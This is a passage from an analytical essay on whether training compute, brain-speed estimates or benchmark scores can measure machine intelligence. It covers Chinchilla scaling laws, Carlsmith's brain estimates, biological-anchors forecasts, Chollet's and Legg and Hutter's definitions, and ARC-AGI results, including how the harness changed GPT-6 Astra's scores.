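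### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose a developer starts with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and then gets ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so each grows by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The corrected formula gives these results:

| | Original run | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
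| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Floor (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

With ten times the compute, the loss falls by only 2.7%, which means the typical probability that the model gives to the right next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. But small differences multiply over a long text, and the larger model would typically give a passage of 100 tokens nearly 200 times the probability that the smaller one gives it. The two penalties, which are the only part of the loss that anyone can remove, together shrink by a third.

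The percentage depends heavily on the starting point. For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the same formula gives a 16% fall in loss for ten times the compute, but the removable part again shrinks by about a third. So the regularity is in the distance from the floor, and nobody can observe the floor directly. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says that it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law, so anyone who extends the curve to larger models is relying on the pattern continuing.

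### Two models with the same compute

The scaling laws also give Barak's claim the standard of good practice it needs, but that standard changed within two years. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for bigger models. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later disagreed, and traced part of the difference to a training setting that the earlier team had kept fixed across runs, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

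DeepMind then tested this advice at full scale by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, the broad academic test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. By the corrected formula, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with a little over 40% of the compute.

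Gopher and Chinchilla would have tied in a ranking by FLOP. Barak can reply that Gopher falls outside his claim because it had too many parameters for its training data. But Gopher followed the usual practice of its time, and the mistake became clear only after Chinchilla was trained. "Local" in his title may therefore have to mean a period of a year or two.

The comparison also raises doubts about mathematics as a proxy for general intelligence. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also did worse on only four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction. Results on single subjects are noisy, so this may be chance, but a buyer who looked only at college mathematics would have chosen Gopher, the weaker model overall.

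### Why lower loss is not yet higher intelligence

Scaling laws predict loss, but few people care about loss for its own sake. Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020 that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They also warned that a smooth loss curve might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on unseen text falls as a power law as compute rises. This is easy to test, because the curve could flatten. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. The strong version is the one that matters for intelligence. They argue that nobody can test it in its current form, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. A larger model that showed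 no new ability would therefore not refute it.

An argument about compression links training compute to intelligence. A model can't memorise text it has never seen, so to predict such text well it has to learn the regularities behind it, and the most compact way to capture them may be to model the world that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that led to it. In some evidence for this view, researchers found that a language model trained on records of Othello games had built an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its moves.

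Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that this sometimes happens but regard the general claim as unproven. One reason to share their caution is that loss is an average over all tokens, most of which involve no difficult reasoning. A model can lower its loss by learning more surnames or the usual layout of a recipe, and the average doesn't distinguish these improvements from better reasoning.

New abilities can also seem sudden because of how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model with 80% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right 11% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy gets it right 60% of the time, so steady improvement per token looks like a leap. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which apparent leaps in arithmetic disappeared once the researchers gave credit for partly correct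 answers.

The philosophers' argument is convincing against the strong hypothesis as they define it, but it depends largely on the word "unexpectedly". If someone names an ability in advance and says how capable a model must be to show it, their claim can be proven wrong.

### From compute to benchmark scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) makes claims of this kind. It compiles the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way, such as the three sizes of Llama 2.

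They then reduced the scores to principal components. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, and they interpreted it as general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

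Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training FLOP:

capability ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

Each family has its own θ, the rate at which its capability rises with compute, and its own starting level ν. The fit was close, with R² (the share of the variation the line explains) above 0.9. This is probably the best direct evidence for Barak's claim, since comparisons within a family are about as local as comparisons can be.

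An R² of 0.9 is weaker evidence when a family has only a few models. With three models evenly spaced in log compute, R² exceeds 0.9 whenever the middle one scores between about a fifth and four-fifths of the way from one of the others to the other. The result is persuasive because the pattern held in many families, including some trained on computer code or many languages. But models in one family often share the same training text, so size and compute increase together, and these data can't show which is responsible for the pattern.

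Training FLOP was a much worse predictor between model families. Ruan and colleagues took tasks that other researchers had described as emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, and used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do. Principal components of benchmark scores often predicted where models would go from near-random to good performance. Training FLOP gave much larger errors, probably because the same amount of compute improves some families more than others. Ruan and colleagues published their predictions in May 2024, before the release of Llama 3.1, and report that they were accurate for its largest model. So at least some supposedly emergent abilities are predictable, but benchmark scores predict them much better than compute does.

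Ruan and colleagues can convert compute between model families by estimating how much a Llama 2 model would have needed to match a given model. In Barak's terms, this is an exchange rate between local currencies. But finding the rate requires testing the models on benchmarks, and one of the main attractions of counting FLOP was avoiding those tests.

Epoch AI has compared training compute with accuracy more directly, across models from different developers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend was much noisier.

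Individual models can fall far from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's first 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, released in April 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released five months later, each used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. On the hardest MATH problems, the Llama model scored 22% and the Qwen model 58%. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 36-point gap would correspond to more than a hundredfold difference in compute. Epoch AI attributes the general advantage of newer models to algorithmic progress. It also warns that the trends leave out many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no compute estimates for them.

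## Comparing computers with brains by operations per second

Barak did not want a scale that could rank people alongside GPT-4, but an older line of argument leads to one based on a machine's speed instead of its training compute. Its supporters estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work, and treat that number as the point where machines could match human intelligence. If the estimate were sound, compute would have a fixed human reference point, which a ranking of models lacks.

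### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina's job fairly well, and robot vision programs do something similar. By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters for an estimate this rough.

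Scaling by volume is the weak step. Moravec also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12 operations per second, a hundred times less.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the close match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if it were one in 3,000, the same match would support an estimate of 10^16 instructions per second.

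### Counting synapses

The futurist Ray Kurzweil reached 10^16 by a different method. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, quotes Kurzweil's calculation that 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each make 10^14 connections, each of which can perform 200 calculations a second. The product is 2 × 10^16, or roughly 10^16. This assumes that every connection always works at full speed, which real ones don't.

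Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, as Moravec did.
- The limit method uses physics. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on about 20 watts, which allows roughly 10^22 irreversible operations per second at most.
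- The communication method estimates the brain's computing capacity from how much information its neurons can pass to one another each second.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, and its central calculation has three terms:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15. Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because spikes use energy. One study he cites estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second, and calculated that a rate of 1.8 would require more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

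The last term is the hardest to settle. The simplest model uses 1 FLOP, because a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which a computer can represent with one addition. Carlsmith's upper value of 100 FLOP covers another researcher's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way the effect changes over time, and leaves some room for learning and for details that neuroscientists may have missed.

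The low values give 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high values give 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Other assumptions from Carlsmith's report give very different answers:

| Assumptions | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low values | 10^13 |
| Kurzweil's values (10^14 connections, 200 calculations a second) | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith's high values | 10^17 |
| The high values, but with 10 spikes a second | 10^18 |
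| Every synapse updated each millisecond, at 1 FLOP per update | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| An artificial neural network to imitate each neuron in detail | 10^21 |
| A simulation of individual molecules | 10^43 |

Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, raises the bottom of the range by a factor of 10,000, even though it is only a different way of writing the program. A full model must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith's estimates for that also happen to span 10^13 to 10^17, so they don't change his overall range.

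He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

The estimates could also be much too high. Carlsmith imagines applying the same method to an NVIDIA V100 chip without understanding how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and its clock ticks 10^9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Someone counting synapses may be making a similar mistake, since neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits are computing.

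### When computers passed these figures

In 1998 the fastest supercomputers ran a few times 10^12 instructions per second. Some years later the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, rated IBM's $30 million Blue Gene at more than 10^14, Moravec's estimate for the brain. It expected IBM's Roadrunner to reach 10^15, which it did in 2008. Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 in 2011, and by 2020 Japan's Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range.

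None of these machines showed anything like general intelligence. They mostly ran scientific simulations, and in 2011 no program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject. GPT-3, the leading language model in 2020, wrote fluently but often failed at simple reasoning.

Moravec predicted that nobody would use a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when the hardware cost about $1,000. He expected hardware to reach that price in the 2020s. A V100 chip delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000 in 2020, so his hardware forecast was quite good.

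He also did not expect machines to match people at everything at once. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computing power slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. If he was right about the order, excellent mathematics is a sign that the flood has reached the foothills, but it is a poor guide to how many other human abilities machines have matched.

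Computer speeds have since risen well beyond all these estimates. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier, small by current standards, delivers 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 40 times the top of Carlsmith's range and 40,000 times Moravec's figure.

### The same speed with different programs

That cluster would run at the same speed whether it was training a language model, forecasting the weather or multiplying random numbers, because speed is a property of the hardware. Intelligence also depends on the program the hardware runs.

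Running the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, it uses 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a seventh of Carlsmith's lowest figure for the brain. No one could have predicted from its operations per second that such a model can discuss more subjects than any one person yet fails at things most people find easy.

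The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is an even simpler case, with 302 neurons whose connections biologists mapped in 1986. If computing when each neuron fires takes a million FLOP/s, Carlsmith's high estimate, the whole worm needs about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which an ordinary phone can supply. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, because researchers didn't know what to program.

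FLOP/s is an incomplete measure even of hardware, because a fast chip sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. *Brain performance in TEPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) therefore proposes comparing how quickly brains and computers move information internally. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of links in a network that a machine can follow each second. The natural equivalent in a brain is a spike crossing a synapse. The paper multiplies its estimates of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain.

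Measuring in TEPS avoids having to guess how many FLOP a spike is equivalent to, but it still depends on uncertain synapse counts and firing rates. Converting the brain's estimated TEPS to FLOP/s, using the ratio found in a few existing computers, gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, near the top of Carlsmith's range. TEPS may well be the fairer way to compare hardware, but without a suitable program, a machine with a brain's TEPS would be no more intelligent than one with a brain's FLOP/s.

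### Whether brain speed is a necessary condition

Defenders of the comparison can reply that they never thought speed alone was enough. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised the need for software, and that Kurzweil gave it a chapter. On this reading, they claim only that a computer far slower than a brain can't match it, however good the program.

Moravec used this idea to explain why early AI disappointed people. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers had to share limited funds among more groups and bought cheaper machines. The power available to each program stayed at about a million instructions per second, which by his measure barely matched an insect's brain. After 1990 it began doubling every year, and programs for reading text and recognising speech improved quickly. This fits Sutton's history of the field, and AI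 surely needs some minimum speed.

But if computing power is only a necessary condition for intelligence, it can only rule machines out. It can't show that a machine is intelligent, which is most of what a proxy is for. The brain estimates also don't establish the minimum computing power needed. Carlsmith compares them to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, 10^15 FLOP/s may be enough for human-level performance with the right program, but a more efficient program might need much less.

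Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient for at least some tasks. If so, the estimate for the brain would be near the minimum number of operations per second those tasks require, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

Hardware may also become plentiful well before anyone finds the right program. One question in another Foresight Institute essay is whether someone would find the program when the computing power to run a human mind was already cheap. In that case, capability could jump suddenly with no change in hardware speed, and anyone tracking only speed would miss it.

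### From brain speed to training compute

Training compute could be used to include the missing program in the calculation. Modern machine learning models get their abilities from training rather than from code developers write by hand, so the compute needed to train a model partly measures how hard its program is to find. Training one image classifier that Carlsmith cites took a billion times as much compute as using it to label a single picture.

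His colleague Ajeya Cotra built her 2020 report on "biological anchors" around this comparison. She asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (roughly, AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution), and when a developer could afford it.

The simplest estimate of a brain's total computation is its speed multiplied by time. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Meta used 38 times that amount to train its largest Llama 3 model, but the model is not the equal of a 32-year-old. Either the brain estimate is too low, or present training methods get less out of each FLOP than a growing child does.

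Cotra allowed for such possibilities by taking a weighted average of several anchors. In some, the training compute rose with how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme anchor counted the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution.

She then projected how fast spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress would close the gap. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

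### Yudkowsky's objection and the forecast since

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized the method in a 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It opens with an early example of using biology to predict a date, Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky distrusted the biological anchors, and he also expected researchers to find new methods that no smooth trend in efficiency could represent, much as people couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. Since many people would be looking for such methods, he thought strong AI would probably arrive before the 2050s.

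In the dialogue, an imagined speaker for Open Philanthropy answers that the forecast still works as a soft upper bound, because new methods can only make the date earlier. The speaker concedes that the date could also be later, since people who don't know how to build an intelligent machine may need far more computation than biology did, and Yudkowsky's character agrees. That concession seems right, and it applies to any attempt to forecast a date from the brain's computing power.

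Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox. He finds that Cotra came fairly close on spending and hardware prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She put it at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later data showed about 200%. Overall, effective compute (computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

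Cotra had said that she had spent the least time on this term, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had questioned it early on. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which moved the expected date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2043 to 2030.

Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so it is almost useless for deciding whether a particular machine has reached human level. But if effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, going from the bottom of that range to the top delays the forecast date for reaching human level by only about four years.

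Alexander sees no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted, but thinks Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates has held up. He is unsure whether averaging so many strange anchors was sound or just lucky. He points out that the corrected date of 2030 matches current expectations, but this doesn't settle the question, because those expectations are forecasts too. Nobody can check how much training compute AGI takes until people agree that somebody has built it.

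## The view that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks

A mathematics score shows what a system can do, and a compute total shows part of what it took to build, but neither shows how much practice the system needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that this matters most. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, if two students reach the same level of skill, the one who studied for a weekend is more intelligent than the one who had three years of lessons.

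### How developers can buy skill

Chollet says that a developer can give a program almost any level of skill at a fixed task, using either built-in knowledge or data. An engineer who solves an IQ-test puzzle can write the solution as a program. The program will pass the test, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. As an example of using data, Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with good responses to them, and answers each new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, this program could play any video game well, but it would fail as soon as the game changed much.

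OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, is a real example. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

People expected more of game-playing programs because they were thinking of human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, which would work on other subjects too. Deep Blue won by searching through moves, so its success at chess doesn't imply that it had this ability. This may also be why mathematics is a better sign of general ability in schoolchildren than in machines. Pupils who sit the same examination have had roughly similar amounts of teaching, so their marks partly reflect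 how well they learn, but language models can differ enormously in how much mathematics they have practised.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet's full formula uses the mathematics of program length, but it simplifies to this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- The tasks in the average make up the scope. Chollet would use tasks that people can learn, and "value" is how much people care about skill at each one.
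- Skill is how well the system performs after practice. Comparisons should use a fixed level that all the systems can reach.
- Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far the test departs from the practice. If the simplest program that does perfectly in practice also passes the test, the difficulty is 0. If neither that program nor anything the developer built in is any help, it is 1.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contained before it began to practise.
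- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, relative to the length of the solution. Repeating a lesson the system has already learned adds nothing, but if a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 0.9. Value and skill are equal, so they can be left out of the comparison. The first system then scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, which makes the first twice as intelligent on this task.

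Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, and Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide to research, not the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. This seems fair, since most people would call an experienced doctor's diagnosis intelligent without asking how long the training took.

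### What this means for mathematics and compute

A mathematics score measures skill, which is only one term in Chollet's formula. Practising similar problems raises both the score and the system's experience, so the score alone can't show whether the system is a good learner. Proofs of open problems are better evidence, because no developer could have trained a model on solutions that didn't exist, and the generalisation difficulty is presumably high. But mathematics is still one subject, and Chollet's measure averages over many subjects.

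The formula counts information and leaves out training compute, but a model trained with more compute has often been trained on more text. Whatever the model learned from that text that helps it solve a new puzzle counts as a prior. If two models reach the same skill and one needed far more relevant text to do it, that model is less intelligent.

Compute spent on a bigger network, however, can improve learning efficiency to some extent. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with more parameters reaches a lower loss on the same amount of text, so it learns more from the same experience. Chollet also says that researchers could add computation efficiency to the definition where computation is expensive, and then all the compute used to reach a given level of skill would count against a system. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, run by the foundation behind Chollet's benchmark, follows this idea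 by plotting each system's score against its cost per task.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems tested on the ARC-AGI benchmark, found that some with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. He reports that it beats many large language models on the benchmark's public puzzles, though a ranking by training compute would put it far below them. But efficiency at one task, like skill at one task, doesn't show general intelligence. Vakde's model can only solve puzzles of this kind, so its average efficiency over everything people can learn would be close to zero.

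### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Chollet was reacting partly to an earlier formal definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
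- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
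- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that make the simpler guess.

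*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One practical reason to doubt that appeal is that people care about complicated environments. A program describing an ordinary office would presumably be very long, so performance in the office would hardly affect the score.

Deep Blue would do badly on this measure. It would earn a high reward at chess and almost none elsewhere, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. A system that could do only mathematics would score badly for the same reason.

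Nobody can compute Υ exactly. To find K, someone would have to check that no shorter program describes the environment. Some of those shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition and suggest estimating it by testing agents in a sample of randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness later set out to build a practical test.

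The result also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer whose programs determine K. Changing machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. On a machine with a single short command for chess, the chess environment would have a very large weight and Deep Blue would appear highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter suggest using only very simple machines. They expect the choice of machine to matter little for highly capable agents, but admit they have no elegant solution.

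Chollet rejects an absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but not survive on Venus, and human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. He would therefore measure AI systems on tasks that matter to humans. This is the more practical choice. A reference machine also gives some tasks more weight than others, so it is better to choose the tasks openly.

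They also disagree about resources. Legg and Hutter say that a rat with human-level learning ability would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They don't count heavy use of compute against a system, but they do count slow learning from data. A system gets no credit under either definition for the compute that went into it.

### From the definition to ARC-AGI

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second one exactly, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. In one task the rule is to find the object that appears most often, and in another it is to extend a diagonal line until it hits an obstacle and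 rebounds.

The rules rely only on knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with or learn very early, such as ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. There are 1,000 tasks, each with a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. In a small initial check, at least one of three people with high IQs solved each task, though Chollet also reported that typical people could solve most of them without practice.

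| Version | Launch | Task | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out a rule from a few example grids | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | The same, with harder puzzles | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn and win unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

The Opus 5 scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Models took about six years to come close to full marks on ARC-AGI-1, and little more than one year on ARC-AGI-2. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored only 24%, although entries must run on limited compute.

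*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the design aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Each version therefore starts with tasks that current models fail. The series is useful for finding weaknesses but poorly suited to tracking progress over many years, because scores fall back towards zero with each new version.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games on grids of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, then get through increasingly difficult levels. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are semi-private for tests run by the organisers and 55 are private for competitions.

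The score depends on how many actions the player takes, which is a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and that a level score couldn't exceed 100%. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), instead describes the baseline as an "upper-median" player and says efficient play can earn up to 115%.

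ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every game, though this doesn't mean that every person can. Alberto says in the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low human figure, but it did at least base its estimate on the official game logs.

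Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

### Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness shows the model the game's current state and carries out the action it chooses. It also controls how much of the model's earlier work the model can see, which matters because a language model retains nothing between requests except what the software saves for it.

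OpenAI had complained about this in July, when the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came from the loss of earlier reasoning and moves.

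ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own system for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model thinks before it acts:

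| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With good memory, even the lowest effort setting beat the best Standard result by 34 points. The maximum effort setting cost the least with both harnesses, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner. Spending during the test was therefore a very misleading sign of ability.

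TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. In late October the news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both of Astra's results.

The Standard score is fairer for ranking models, but the higher score seems more informative about how well Astra learns, since we wouldn't test a person's learning by erasing their thoughts after every move. Chollet largely accepts this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to all users, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. A custom harness can hide a complete failure to generalise. With a hand-crafted harness,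 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

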